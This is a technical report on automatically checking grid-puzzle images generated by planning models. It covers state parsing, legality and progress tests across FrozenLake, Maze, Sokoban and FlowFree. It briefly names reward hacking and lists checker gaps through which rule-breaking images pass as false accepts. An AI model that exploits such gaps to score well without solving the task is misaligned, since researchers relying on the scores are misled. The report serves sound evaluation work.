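# Automatically checking generated grid-state images against environment rules

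## Grid worlds, models that plan in images, and the parts of a checker

Some image and video models solve a maze or puzzle by starting from a picture of the board and generating pictures of it at successive points in play until one shows the puzzle solved. The rules are few and exact, so an ordinary program can convert each generated picture into a description of the board and check whether each step between pictures obeys the rules. Researchers use these programs to score and train models, and sometimes to interrupt a solution that has already gone wrong.

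### Grid environments and their rules

A grid environment consists of a set of states, a set of moves, a transition rule and a goal. A state is a complete description of the board at one moment. The transition rule T takes a state s and a move a and either gives the next state, T(s, a), or forbids the move. The goal is a condition that some states meet. A *symbolic state* describes the board in discrete terms, such as which cell holds the agent, each box and each hole. A *transition* is the change from one symbolic state s to the next, s′, and it is *legal* if some move a gives T(s, a) = s′.

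Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Planning*, give a board small enough to work through by hand:

```
H  .  .
.  G  H
.  .  E
```

E is an elf, G is a gift that marks the goal, and H is a hole in the ice. With cells numbered by row and column from the top left, the elf is at (3,3). Moving right or down would take it off the board, and moving up would drop it into the hole at (2,3). It can only go left to (3,2), and from there one move up reaches the gift at (2,2). The gift and the holes never move, so the only part of the symbolic state that changes is the elf's cell, which is a pair of numbers.

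That board belongs to FrozenLake, a standard toy environment for reinforcement learning. The player crosses a frozen lake from start to goal, moving one cell up, down, left or right at a time, without falling into a hole. In the Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake* documentation, the ice is slippery by default, so the player goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. In Xu and colleagues' version, every move shifts the player exactly one cell in the chosen direction. Rules for mistakes also differ. Walking into a hole ends the game in the Farama version, while Xu and colleagues count it as an invalid move. In *Simulation to Rules* (2025), where a model describes FrozenLake boards in text, a move off the edge fails and leaves the agent in place. Whoever writes a checker has to choose one set of rules and apply it consistently.

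In Maze, the agent moves in the same four directions from a start to a goal and may not pass through walls, so two neighbouring cells can have no legal transition between them.

MiniBehavior takes its name from *Mini-BEHAVIOR* by Jin, Hu and colleagues (2023), a grid world of twenty household chores. The simplest chore is installing a printer, which means moving it from the floor onto a table and then switching it on. Xu and colleagues omit the last step, so the agent only has to walk to a cell beside the printer, pick it up, walk to a cell beside the table and drop it there. The agent cannot walk through the table, or through the printer before picking it up.

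In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target cells. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents the game's state as a pair (p, B), where p is the player's cell and B is the set of cells that hold boxes. Stepping onto free floor changes only p. Stepping into a box pushes it one cell further if the cell beyond is free floor. The puzzle is solved when B equals the set of targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so legal moves can still leave a box in a corner and the puzzle unsolvable. *Temporal Backtracking Search for Test-time Generative Video Reasoning* (Jun, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls this a dead state.

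FlowFree is a puzzle with no agent. The board starts with pairs of coloured dots, and the solver joins each pair with a path of the same colour. The paths must not overlap, and together they must fill the board. The state is the colour of every cell, and a video of a solution shows the paths growing.

All these boards are small. Xu and colleagues train on FrozenLake and Maze boards from 3×3 to 6×6 and test on boards up to 7×7, so the player has at most 49 possible positions. The number of states grows faster in Sokoban because the boxes move too. A 10×10 board with three boxes, the largest Zhu and colleagues generate, would have about 15.7 million combinations of player and box positions if every cell were floor. Walls reduce that number, and a computer can search a space of that size, but Zhu and colleagues still cap the search and discard any puzzle their solver cannot finish within the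 cap.

### Planning in images

Most models that plan a route write it as a list of moves, such as "left, up". Xu and colleagues asked whether a model could plan without words. Their model receives a first picture, v₀, and generates v₁, v₂ and so on, sampling each new picture conditional on v₀ and the pictures generated so far. A correct plan for the board above has two pictures, the first with the elf at (3,2) and the second with the elf at (2,2). The model doesn't output the moves, so a reader has to infer each one from the difference between two consecutive pictures.

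To keep language out altogether, Xu and colleagues used the Large Vision Model, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on images and video frames but no text. It encodes each picture as 256 tokens from a fixed codebook and generates the next picture one token at a time, as a language model generates text.

Other methods also use text. In *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025), Li, Wu and colleagues had a model alternate written reasoning steps with pictures of the resulting board. The model was given a list of moves and had to work out where they led. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2026) describes a setting closer to planning, in which the model predicts one move in a Maze or Sokoban puzzle, draws the resulting board, and repeats. In *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), some models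 write out the board as a text grid after each move, so there is no picture to read.

If a model states its move, a program can compare the picture with the statement. But if the model only draws, the program can't tell from the output whether an odd change on the board is an allowed move drawn incorrectly or a forbidden move drawn accurately.

Xu and colleagues' model generates one picture per step, whereas video models often use many frames for a single move. Jun and colleagues prompt theirs for a red circle that slides smoothly along the maze, so some frames show the circle halfway between two cells, a position the symbolic description cannot represent. Their standard clip has 81 frames, which gives about eight frames per move for a ten-move solution but barely one per move for their longest mazes, which take 78 steps. Zhu and colleagues also train a video model, but each move in their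 training videos takes exactly one change of frame. A checker therefore needs to know how many frames a given video model uses per move.

### Why a picture needs checking

Video generators learn mainly to produce plausible footage, and Zhu and colleagues see the central difficulty as the fact that plausible footage can still be incorrect. Before reinforcement learning, their fine-tuned model sometimes "solved" a Sokoban puzzle with a shortcut that looked reasonable but broke the pushing rules.

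Xu and colleagues show similar failures from their best model. Agents vanish, jump across the board or walk through maze walls, and some steps seem to go left and right at once. Each image may be fine by itself, and the fault may show only when one compares adjacent images. In one maze, the model made an invalid move and then planned an optimal route from where it had landed, so someone who looked only at the later images would not notice the error.

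Success can therefore be judged by two standards. *End-state success* requires only that the last image show the goal reached. *Strict success* also requires every transition on the way there to be legal. Jun and colleagues use the strict standard and also record the first frame at which a video fails it.

A simpler method is to store pictures of one correct solution and count the pixels that differ. This penalises other solutions that are equally good. An empty 4×4 board has twenty shortest routes between opposite corners, and a comparison with any one of them penalises the other nineteen. Pixels also differ for reasons unrelated to the puzzle. Xu and colleagues found that their model's image tokenizer leaves visible artefacts even when it only encodes and decodes a true picture of the board.

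Pixel counts can also be too lenient. If the elf is missing from a 6×6 board, only one cell in 36 is wrong, less than 3 per cent of the picture, but the board is unplayable. Zhu and colleagues report how closely outputs match a reference solution, but they also test the rules separately, because matching alone can reject valid alternatives and accept plausible violations. Xu and colleagues treat two pictures as the same state when they show the same configuration, even if the pixels differ.

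### The parts of a checker

A *checker* compares the states shown in images, which takes more work than comparing their pixels. It consists of a state parser, a set of legality rules and a measure of progress.

The *state parser* is the program that turns a generated image into a symbolic state, typically by dividing the picture into cells and locating the pieces. Every later verdict depends on it, so if it puts the elf in the wrong cell, the checker can return a wrong verdict even when its rules are correct. The checker makes a *false accept* when it passes a step or trajectory that breaks the rules, and a *false reject* when it fails one that obeys them.

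The legality rules test whether a single move leads from one symbolic state to the next. For FrozenLake, a program can try all four moves and check whether any of them produces the next state. This requires no reference solution, so an unusual route passes as long as each step is legal.

*Progress* is a fall in the estimated number of moves left to the goal. On a small board, a program can compute that number exactly with breadth-first search, which explores every position one move away, then two moves away, and so on until it finds the goal. On the board above, the elf has two moves left at (3,3) and one at (3,2). A checker has to test progress and legality separately, because a transition can pass one test and fail the other. If a picture shows the elf jumping diagonally from (3,3) straight to the gift, the number of moves left falls from two to zero, the largest fall possible, but the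 transition is illegal. A step from (3,2) to (3,1) is legal but takes the elf further from the gift.

Xu and colleagues divide the work slightly differently. Their "dynamics interpreter" handles both parsing and legality, and their "progress estimator" handles the rest. They also allow for a *learned judge*, a neural model that evaluates an image or a transition without coded rules, although their experiments use coded rules.

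### Metric, reward and monitor

The simplest use of a checker is as a metric. Researchers let a model attempt a set of test puzzles, run the checker over the finished pictures, and report the share of attempts that succeed.

Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the right answer, here pictures or videos of correct solutions. The model learns to imitate them, but the procedure doesn't test whether the pictures it generates by itself obey the rules. Reinforcement learning from a checkable reward adds that test. The model generates an attempt, a program such as a checker scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The danger is *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well without doing the task that the reward was meant to measure.

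Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both train their models with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). From one starting point, Xu and colleagues' model generates a group of ten possible next boards, while Zhu and colleagues' generates a group of sixteen whole videos. GRPO scores each candidate relative to the rest of its group, so the researchers don't need to train a second model to estimate how good a score is. An added penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from a fixed reference version of itself. If every candidate in a group earns the same reward, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from.

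A checker can also monitor the search for a solution. Jun and colleagues have a video model generate a candidate solution, use a checker to find the first frame that fails, keep a valid stretch of frames from before it, and have the model regenerate the rest. The checker determines where to restart and which restarts to prioritize, but the model still has to find the correct next move.

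## Reading a symbolic state from a generated image

A colour frame of 512 by 512 pixels, the size Jun and colleagues use, has 786,432 numbers, and their state parser for mazes reduces them to the row and column of one red circle. Screenshots from a real game would be easy to parse, because the game only draws boards that can exist. A generative model can draw the elf twice or leave it out, and then no symbolic state fits the picture. A parser therefore needs one extra output, ⊥, for pictures that show no possible board. Without it, the parser has to match every picture to some board, and the rest of the checker then checks a board that the model never drew.

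### What the programmer supplies

The programmer has to give each of these parsers the number of rows and columns, the position of each cell, the appearance of the objects and a list of which objects can move, because none of the parsers infers the game from the picture.

If the board fills a picture W pixels wide and has n columns, column c covers the pixels from (c − 1)W/n to cW/n. Jun and colleagues' hardest flat mazes have 15 columns, so on a 512-pixel frame each cell would be about 34 pixels wide. The formula works only while the board stays in place. If the maze drifts 20 pixels to the right, the formula assigns a circle in the middle of its cell to the next cell, even though the circle hasn't moved relative to the walls. Jun and colleagues prompt the video model for a static camera, no zoom and an unchanged maze, but the model may not comply, and their parser uses the original geometry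 either way.

A parser can get an object's appearance from the puzzle's first picture, which the researchers rendered themselves, or from a stored record. Zhu and colleagues store the grid layout, endpoint locations, object states and goal conditions with every puzzle they generate. They also vary the colour themes, so a parser that relies on colour needs the right palette for each puzzle.

This information takes almost no extra work to record, since the same program that draws the puzzle can save it. The parser can then copy the walls, holes and targets from the record and search the picture only for things that move. The resulting symbolic state is partly read from the picture and partly copied from the original puzzle, and the copied part stays the same even if the model has redrawn the walls.

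### Finding the agent in *Visual Planning*

Xu and colleagues built a parser that compares a picture of the board before a step with the model's picture of the board after it. The parser cuts both pictures into cells according to the grid size and converts them to greyscale, which makes the comparison depend less on colour and more on shape. It then compares the cell that held the agent in the earlier picture with every cell in the later one.

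The measure of similarity is intersection over union (IoU). Lay one cell over the other, and let A be the pixels that the agent covers in the old cell and B the pixels that some shape covers in the new one. Then

```
IoU = (pixels in both A and B) / (pixels in A or B or both)
```

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical shapes and 0 for shapes that share no pixels. The parser takes the cell with the highest score as the agent's new position and infers the move by comparing it with the old one. IoU compares sets of pixels, but a greyscale cell contains shades, so an earlier step has to decide which pixels belong to a shape, for instance with a brightness cut-off. Xu and colleagues don't describe this step.

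Suppose the elf covers 40 of the 100 pixels in its cell. The model redraws it one cell to the left, slightly out of place, so that 34 of its 40 pixels overlap the old outline. The score is 34/(40 + 40 − 34), or about 0.74. A hole elsewhere covers 60 pixels, 24 of which fall inside the elf's outline, so it scores 24/(40 + 60 − 24), or about 0.32. Empty ice scores 0. The elf's score is much higher than the others, even though the model didn't reproduce it exactly.

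If the model leaves the elf out, the hole has the highest score. Because some score is always the highest, this step always reports an agent somewhere and cannot return ⊥.

Xu and colleagues therefore add a second measurement, the mean squared error (MSE) between the pixels of each cell and those of the same cell in the earlier picture. In a normal move, two cells change a lot, the one the agent leaves and the one it enters. If the MSE exceeds a preset threshold in two cells, the parser treats them as the possible source and destination of a move. If it does so in only one, the parser treats the agent as having disappeared and marks the transition invalid.

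Suppose the elf differs from the ice by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. When the elf leaves a cell, 40 of the cell's 100 pixels change by that amount, and the MSE is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. Suppose the model's redrawing also shifts every pixel on the board by 0.05, which gives an MSE of 0.0025 in cells where nothing happened. The MSE from the elf's move is forty times larger, so many thresholds would separate the two. Xu and colleagues don't publish the threshold they use. They also don't explain what the parser does when its two measurements disagree, for example when the cell with the highest IoU isn't one of the cells that changed.

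The parser also depends on a good earlier picture. During reinforcement learning, that picture comes from a stored trajectory, and the model generates only the later one. In testing, only the starting board is a true picture. If the same parser scores these test runs, from the second step onwards it compares two generated pictures and looks for the agent in whichever cell it chose last time, so a badly drawn agent in one picture becomes the pattern for finding it in the next.

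MiniBehavior needs two more tests because the agent can pick up the printer and put it down. The parser detects a pick when the IoU between the printer's cell before and after the step falls below a threshold. It detects a drop when the MSE of a cell in the table region increases sharply.

In both cases the agent stands still, and only one cell changes unless the agent's own picture does too. That would be invalid under the disappearance rule, so the parser has to run the pick and drop tests first or exempt the printer and table cells from the rule. Xu and colleagues don't say which it does. The tests can also pass when the printer hasn't been picked up or dropped. The pick test checks only that the printer's old cell no longer looks like the printer, which would also be true if the model had smudged it. The drop test needs only a large change in the table's cell, which an elf drawn on top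 of the table would also cause. Comparing the changed cell with the printer's original appearance would be stricter, but Xu and colleagues don't mention doing this.

They leave out further edge cases "for brevity". Anyone reproducing the parser would have to take those cases, the thresholds and the order of the tests from their released code.

### Reading colours, changes, templates and digits

In FlowFree, the colour of each cell is the state, so greyscale would be a poor choice. Zhu and colleagues take the last frame and compute the mean colour of every cell. Averaging keeps the blended pixels along the edge of a path from counting as errors. A parser can then convert each average to a symbol by choosing the nearest colour in the puzzle's palette, although Zhu and colleagues don't specify this step.

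An average also discards the arrangement of colours within the cell. If the model paints half a cell pure red and half pure blue, the mean is a medium purple, and on a board with a purple path the parser could read that cell as part of the path. Checking the spread of colours within the cell would reveal the mistake, because a cleanly painted cell has little spread and this one has a lot.

Zhu and colleagues' Maze videos show a path being drawn from start to goal, so the parser needs to find the path and doesn't have to follow an agent. Zhu and colleagues compare the first frame with the last and keep the pixels that changed. This *change mask* removes the static background and doesn't require a picture of what the path should look like. But it also includes any other pixels that changed, such as a patch of wall that changes shade during the video.

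Zhu and colleagues describe both readings for their comparison with a reference solution but don't say whether their rule tests also use them. For Sokoban, they decode each video into a sequence of up, down, left and right moves and check how the player and boxes move, but they don't explain how they find the player or boxes in a frame.

Jun and colleagues use template matching for their mazes and for Sokoban. In the maze, the parser cuts a small image of the player out of the first frame, where it knows the player's exact position. It then searches for that template in each later frame by normalised cross-correlation. In its usual form, the score for placing template T at position u in frame I is

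```
             Σ (T(x) − mean T) · (I(x+u) − mean I)
score(u) = ─────────────────────────────────────────────
           √[ Σ (T(x) − mean T)² · Σ (I(x+u) − mean I)² ]
```

The sums run over the pixels x of the template, and "mean I" is the average pixel value in the part of the frame beneath the template. The score is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for an unrelated patch. Subtracting the means and dividing by the spread cancels any uniform change in brightness or contrast, so the player still matches if the whole frame turns slightly darker. Changes in shape or size lower the score.

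Once the parser has the best position, it converts the pixel coordinates into a cell using the known geometry of the maze. For Sokoban, it maps the centres of the player and the box to cells in the same way. Each board in this version has a single box, so the parser doesn't need to distinguish between boxes.

The template search differs from Xu and colleagues' parser in two ways that matter for video. It takes its template from the first frame, which is a true picture of the board, so errors in one frame don't spoil the template for the next. It also searches over pixel positions, whereas Xu and colleagues compare whole cells. This lets it find a circle that is sliding from one cell to another, which would appear as two half circles if the frame were first cut into cells.

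A fixed template is less reliable when the player's appearance legitimately changes. In the 3D mazes, the player is a yellow ball that climbs ladders through stacked blocks, which Jun and colleagues say is harder to track. They add checks on patches of connected pixels to catch what they call identity swaps at ladders, but the tracker still loses the ball in long videos on the largest of these mazes.

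The Sliding Puzzle is a square of numbered tiles with one blank space, and the solver slides neighbouring tiles into the blank until the numbers are in order. The tiles differ only in their numbers, which Jun and colleagues read with EasyOCR, an optical character recognition (OCR) program. They render the numbers in a large font to make them easier to recognise. The parser reads only stable frames, in which no tile is halfway through a move. It compares each stable board with the next and checks that exactly one tile has moved into the blank next to it.

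A 3×3 board contains the numbers 1 to 8 and a blank, each exactly once, which helps to catch misreadings. There are 9! = 362,880 possible boards. If OCR could return any of the nine symbols in any cell, there would be 9⁹, or about 387 million, possible readings, and fewer than one in a thousand would be a possible board. If OCR reads an 8 as a 3, the board appears to have two 3s and no 8, and the parser flags a duplicate tile. The parser cannot determine whether OCR misread a correct image or the model drew a second 3, so an OCR error may lead to a false reject. If OCR swaps the 3 and the 8, the board still contains every number once and passes this test, although the comparison with the previous board will probably fail.

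Because the parser reads the board only at rest, it can also miss a pause between moves. If one tile slides into the blank and another follows so quickly that no frame between them counts as stable, the next stable board differs from the last by two moves. The test for a single moved tile then fails, even though both moves were legal. How often this happens depends on how the parser decides that a board is at rest, and Jun and colleagues don't give the criterion.

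### Hard images

Each parser's description is clearest for a picture that shows an ordinary move. The table below applies Xu and colleagues' two measurements to seven FrozenLake pictures, assuming that the model draws everything cleanly and that the agent and any hole land on empty ice.

| What the generated picture shows | Cells with a large change | Best match for the old agent | Published rule for that number of changes |
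|---|---|---|---|
| Agent moves one cell | 2 | New cell | Possible move |
| Agent vanishes | 1 | Some other object | Invalid |
| Agent stays, copy appears | 1 | Old cell or the copy | Invalid |
| Agent leaves, two copies appear | 3 | Either copy | None |
| Agent stays, nothing else changes | 0 | Old cell | None |
| Agent stays, one hole moves | 2 | Old cell | Possible move |
| Agent moves, one hole moves | 4 | New cell | None |

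#### Two agents

If a copy of the agent appears while the original stays put, only one cell changes, so the disappearance rule correctly rejects the image even though nothing has disappeared. An agent that leaves its cell and appears on both sides of it is harder to catch. This could realistically happen, since some of the failures Xu and colleagues show look like steps to the left and right at once. In this case, three cells change, and the IoU comparison picks the copy that looks more like the original. If that copy is in a legal neighbouring cell and no other test counts the agents, the parser reports an ordinary move and the checker wrongly accepts the image. Xu and colleagues define invented objects as invalid, so the image should be rejected, but they don't describe a test that would reject it.

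Jun and colleagues list duplicate players among the failures their maze checker detects. A template search can find them by looking for a second strong match away from the first. This requires a cut-off for a strong match, which they don't report. A low cut-off would flag any object that resembles the player, and a high one would miss a faint copy. A Sokoban parser also needs the expected number of boxes, because a second box should count as an error in Jun and colleagues' puzzles, which have one, but may be normal in Zhu and colleagues', which have up to three. Neither group describes a test for an extra box.

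#### A half-drawn agent

If the model draws only half of the 40-pixel elf in the new cell, the IoU is 20/40 = 0.5. This is still higher than the hole's 0.32, so the parser finds the agent in the right place. The cell the agent left still has an MSE of 0.10, but the cell it entered has only 0.05. With a threshold of 0.03, both cells count as changed and the parser reports a move. At 0.07, only the old cell counts as changed and the parser reports a disappearance. Both thresholds handle a complete elf correctly and ignore the background noise in the example, so tests on clean pictures would not reveal the difference.

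Whether a half-drawn elf in the correct cell should count depends on the purpose of the check. A researcher interested in planning might accept it because it shows where the model placed the agent, while someone who wants every image to be a well-formed board would reject it. Whoever sets the threshold decides between these standards, even if they only meant to filter out noise.

If the model draws less of the elf, the position becomes unreliable. At 10 pixels, the IoU is 0.25 and the hole is a better match. Jun and colleagues separate appearance failures from tracking failures, so their checker can at least report that the player looks wrong without assigning it a new position. They don't say how poor a match must be to fall into either category.

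#### An agent that stays put

When the generated image shows no change, the IoU comparison correctly finds the agent in its old cell, but Xu and colleagues don't say how they classify this result. On a strict reading it is illegal, because waiting isn't one of the four moves they list for FrozenLake and Maze. It could also fit their category for legal moves that make no progress. The classification affects training because their reward penalises an illegal move and gives zero for a legal one that doesn't help.

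When reading video, the parser has to accept consecutive frames that show no move. Zhu and colleagues cap Sokoban solutions at 60 moves and use 81-frame videos. With one move per frame change, even the longest solution leaves 20 of the 80 changes without a move, so a checker that rejected every still frame would reject correct videos. They don't say whether a pause in the middle of a solution is as acceptable as one at the end. Jun and colleagues spread a single move over several frames, so the agent often stays in the same cell from one frame to the next. They flag "stalled segments" in the Sliding Puzzle, but don't say how long a board must be still before it counts as stalled.

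In *ViDecide*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a video model on the same three games as Zhu and colleagues. The model generates a special frame when it has finished, so the video doesn't need still frames at the end. The parser has to recognise the special frame as an end marker and not read it as a board.

#### A hole that moves

Suppose the elf makes a legal move to the left while a hole on the other side of the board shifts by one cell. Xu and colleagues' IoU comparison finds the elf in the right place, so the move looks legal. The only sign of the error is that four cells have changed, while the published rules cover changes to one or two. If the parser copies the holes from the original puzzle, it returns a symbolic state that is a valid board but differs from the one in the image, and the checker would accept the step. If the hole moves while the elf stays still, two cells change,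 and the parser might mistake the hole's old and new positions for the source and destination of a move. The IoU comparison would contradict that, since the elf hasn't left its cell.

Jun and colleagues' maze checker has a similar gap. It tests the player's path against the stored walls, so if the model erases a wall and sends the player through the opening, the checker correctly reports a wall crossing. But none of the failures Jun and colleagues list clearly covers erasing a wall that the player never approaches. FlowFree is better protected, because Zhu and colleagues explicitly test whether the coloured dots at the ends of each path are still there.

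Xu and colleagues' parser already computes what it would need to detect the moved hole. For an ordinary step in FrozenLake, it could require that only the agent's old and new cells change, and that both do. This rule would also reject the split agent. However, it would increase false rejects, because a drawing artefact in any third cell would fail a correct step. The risk grows with board size because an artefact can occur in more cells.

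A hole can also fade slowly. If it disappears evenly over ten steps, each pixel changes by a tenth of the full amount per step, and because MSE squares the difference, the error at each step is a hundredth of what a sudden disappearance would cause. With the elf's figure of 0.10 for a complete change, that is 0.001 per step, well below the 0.0025 that the example allows for background noise. Comparing neighbouring pictures would therefore miss the fade, but comparing the fixed parts of each picture with the first picture would detect it, because the difference accumulates until it crosses the threshold.

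## Judging a step by its legality and its progress

Once a parser has turned two consecutive images into symbolic states, the rest of the checker needs only those states to decide whether the game allows the change and whether the change brings the goal closer. Both decisions are easy in FrozenLake, but in Sokoban and FlowFree judging progress is much harder than judging legality.

### Legality as a property of two states

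A picture of the elf standing on the gift shows a possible board, but not whether the elf walked there or jumped. Legality is therefore a property of a pair of states, s and s′, and requires an allowed move that leads from s to s′. Jun and colleagues call a video valid only if every consecutive pair passes, so a single illegal transition invalidates the whole video, even if the later moves are sensible.

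The definition ignores everything that happened before s, which works only if s records whatever the rules depend on. In Jun and colleagues' Keys-and-Doors puzzle, the player has to collect every key in a maze before going to the door. If the state contained only the player's cell, the same step onto the door could be correct or a mistake, depending on whether the player had already collected every key. Adding the uncollected keys to the state solves this. They can be read from the picture, because each key disappears when the player reaches it.

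### The dynamics interpreter and the progress estimator

Xu and colleagues define their two functions directly on pictures. If V is the set of pictures, A the set of valid actions and E the set of invalid ones, then

```
dynamics interpreter   D : V × V → A ∪ E
progress estimator     P : V → ℕ
```

The interpreter takes the picture before a step and the picture after it, and returns the action that connects them. E includes actions that break the environment's constraints, such as walking through a wall, and changes that no action could cause, such as the arrival of an invented object. The estimator takes one picture and returns the number of moves left to the goal. Together they sort every possible next picture v′ into one of three classes:

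```
optimal                  D(v, v′) is in A, and P(v′) < P(v)
valid but non-optimal    D(v, v′) is in A, and P(v′) ≥ P(v)
invalid                  D(v, v′) is in E
```

The definition of an invalid step doesn't depend on P, so an illegal transition is invalid even if it reduces the distance. Xu and colleagues assign a reward to each class when they train their model.

The split also helps diagnose failures. Xu and colleagues examined the failed test runs of a model trained only to imitate correct solutions. Depending on the task, between 61 and 78 per cent of those runs contained at least one invalid action. The others broke no rule but failed because they took a non-optimal route. The two kinds of failure need different remedies, and a failure rate alone would not distinguish them.

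### A worked example

The 3×3 board from the start of the report has the elf at (3,3), the gift at (2,2), and holes at (1,1) and (2,3). To find the number of moves left from each cell, the program starts at the gift and gives it 0. The gift's neighbours (1,2), (2,1) and (3,2) get 1, while (2,3) gets no number because it is a hole. Next, the program gives 2 to the neighbours of those cells that don't have a number yet, which are (1,3), (3,1) and (3,3). No free cells remain, so the search ends with this map:

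```
H  1  2
1  0  H
2  1  2
```

The elf can retrace any step, so the route from the gift to a cell is as long as the route back. A single search from the gift can therefore find the distance for every cell on the board. Xu and colleagues use breadth-first search to build such a distance map. The checker can then measure a step's progress by looking up two cells.

The elf starts with two moves left. Suppose the model generates four candidates for the next picture, and the parser reads each of them correctly:

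| Next picture | Elf's new cell | Move that produces it | Moves left | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elf one cell to the left | (3,2) | Left | 1 | Optimal |
| Elf in the hole above | (2,3) | None allowed | None | Invalid |
| Elf on the gift | (2,2) | None | 0 | Invalid |
| No elf on the board | None | None | None | Invalid |

Under the Farama Foundation's rules, the step into the hole would be a legal transition to a state from which the elf can never reach the gift. P would then need a value for "never", which no natural number can represent. If a programmer used 0 as a placeholder, the hole would have the same value as the goal.

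The diagonal jump leaves the fewest remaining moves of the four, so only the legality test rules it out. When the elf is missing from the picture, the checker has no position to look up and must reject the picture before consulting the map.

From (3,2), moving up reaches the gift and is optimal. Moving left to (3,1) raises the distance to the gift from 1 to 2, so that step is valid but non-optimal.

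On this board, a step leaves the distance unchanged only if the elf stands still. If the cells were coloured like a chessboard, every move would take the elf to a cell of the other colour. The number of moves to the gift is even from one colour and odd from the other, so each move changes it by exactly one. The same argument holds for every FrozenLake and Maze board. The equals sign in the definition of a non-optimal step therefore matters on these boards only if the interpreter accepts a picture in which the agent hasn't moved.

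### Legal pushes in Sokoban

A Sokoban checker has to predict the positions of the boxes as well as the player. The pushing rule has four cases, where p is again the player's cell and a is the direction of the move. A cell is free if it holds neither a wall nor a box, and targets count as floor.

```
q = p + a     the cell the player steps into
r = q + a     the cell beyond it

q is free                          new state: player at q, boxes unchanged
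q holds a box and r is free        new state: player at q, that box at r
q is a wall                        forbidden
q holds a box and r is not free    forbidden
```

The checker tries all four directions and compares each predicted state with the one the parser read. Suppose the player is at (2,2), with a box to its right at (2,3). In the next picture the player is at (2,1) and the box is at (2,2), so both have moved one cell to the left. Under the rule, the box stays at (2,3) when the player moves left, so the checker rejects the transition as a pull. It also rejects a push that moves two boxes at once, because the cell beyond the first box isn't free.

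Zhang and colleagues wrote a stricter set of rules for *ViDecide* in November 2026. They objected that the earlier evaluation by Zhu and colleagues could accept a Sokoban video in which up to half of the transitions were invalid. Their own checker replays the whole video and reports the first violation. For Sokoban, it applies these rules:

- No object may appear from nowhere or vanish.
- Every change between consecutive settled states, in which all the objects rest in cells, must be a legal move or push.
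- If two moves happen within one transition, the state between them must appear in a frame.
- The video must end with every box on a target.

If a box teleports, the step fails because no legal move produces that change. In the other planning tasks that Zhang and colleagues took from the VBVR-MultiStep collection, the rules explicitly forbid teleporting.

The ban on vanishing objects is useful even though a legal push never changes the number of boxes. Zhang and colleagues' videos show each move over four frames, so a box could disappear halfway through a slide and return in the correct cell. The settled states before and after would then form a legal pair. Reading the player, boxes and targets in every frame may let the checker catch the disappearance. It may also reveal a missing target, which a parser that copied the targets from the original puzzle would miss.

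The rule about two moves resolves a problem with fast videos, which may not show every move. On the FrozenLake board, the diagonal jump from (3,3) to (2,2) has the same start and end as two legal moves, left and then up, so a checker that accepted any pair of states two moves apart would pass the jump. It could also pass an illegal route, because moving up and then left connects the same cells but goes through the hole. If the two-move rule applied to FrozenLake, the transition would pass only when some frame showed the elf at (3,2). The checker might then wrongly reject a video in which the elf moves correctly but too quickly for any frame to show it there.

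### Legal moves that lose the game

Xu and colleagues expect reliable progress signals to be the main difficulty in extending their method to more complex pictures. A small Sokoban room shows why progress is hard to judge even when the picture is easy to read. In the room below, P is the player, B is a box, T is its target and # is a wall.

```
#  #  #  #  #  #
#  .  .  .  T  #
#  P  B  .  .  #
#  .  .  .  .  #
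#  #  #  #  #  #
```

In (row, column) coordinates counted inside the walls, the player is at (2,1), the box at (2,2) and the target at (1,4). The shortest solution takes five moves. The player pushes the box right twice, walks down and right to get beneath it, and pushes it up.

Suppose the player walks up to (1,1), then right to (1,2), and pushes the box down to (3,2). All three moves are legal. But the box now touches the bottom wall, and to push it up the player would have to stand inside that wall. The player can push the box along the bottom row but never off it, so the puzzle is unsolvable, even though the player can keep making legal moves.

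The three-way split doesn't distinguish a step that wastes time from one that makes a solution impossible. Just before the fatal push, with the player at (1,2), the shortest solution takes seven moves. If the player moved one cell to the right instead, it would take eight. After the push, no solution exists, yet both steps count as valid but non-optimal. Xu and colleagues don't face this problem in FrozenLake or Maze, where the agent can always walk back.

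Jun and colleagues therefore add a breadth-first search to their Sokoban checker. It starts from the current state and explores legal moves until it either solves the puzzle or runs out of new states. If it finds a solution, the solution's length is the number of remaining moves. If it runs out of states, the puzzle is dead. A single search outwards from the solved state works in FrozenLake but not in Sokoban, because the player can't undo a push by pulling. Searching from the current state still takes little compute when there is only one box. The room above has 12 cells for the player and 11 others for the box, so it has 132 states. Their largest boards, at 12×12, have at most 20,592.

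They turn the number of remaining moves into a score:

```
progress = 1 − remaining / initial
```

Here "initial" is the length of the shortest solution from the starting board. Along the five-move solution, the score rises by a fifth with each move:

| Move | Remaining moves | Progress | Steps between box and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Right, pushing | 4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Right, pushing | 3 | 0.4 | 1 |
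| Down | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Up, pushing | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Dividing by the initial length puts easy and hard puzzles on a common scale, with 0 at the start and 1 at the solution. The score can fall below zero. If the player's first move is up instead of right, six moves remain and the score is 1 − 6/5 = −0.2. The formula has no finite value in a dead state, which is one reason for reporting dead states separately. Jun and colleagues describe their dead-state flag as marking a cornered box with no solution. In the example the box is against an edge, not in a corner, but an exhaustive search would still find no solution.

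The dead-state and remaining-moves tests help Jun and colleagues choose where to restart a failed video. Their earlier version judged a partial solution mainly by how long it had stayed legal, so it could favor one that stayed legal for a long time but ended in a dead state. With the amount of search and its layout held fixed, the tests raised the share of Sokoban puzzles solved by 4.2 to 10.2 percentage points. They didn't help when the model generated whole new videos instead. These results are good evidence that the tests improve the choice of restart point, but they don't measure how often the tests classify a state correctly.

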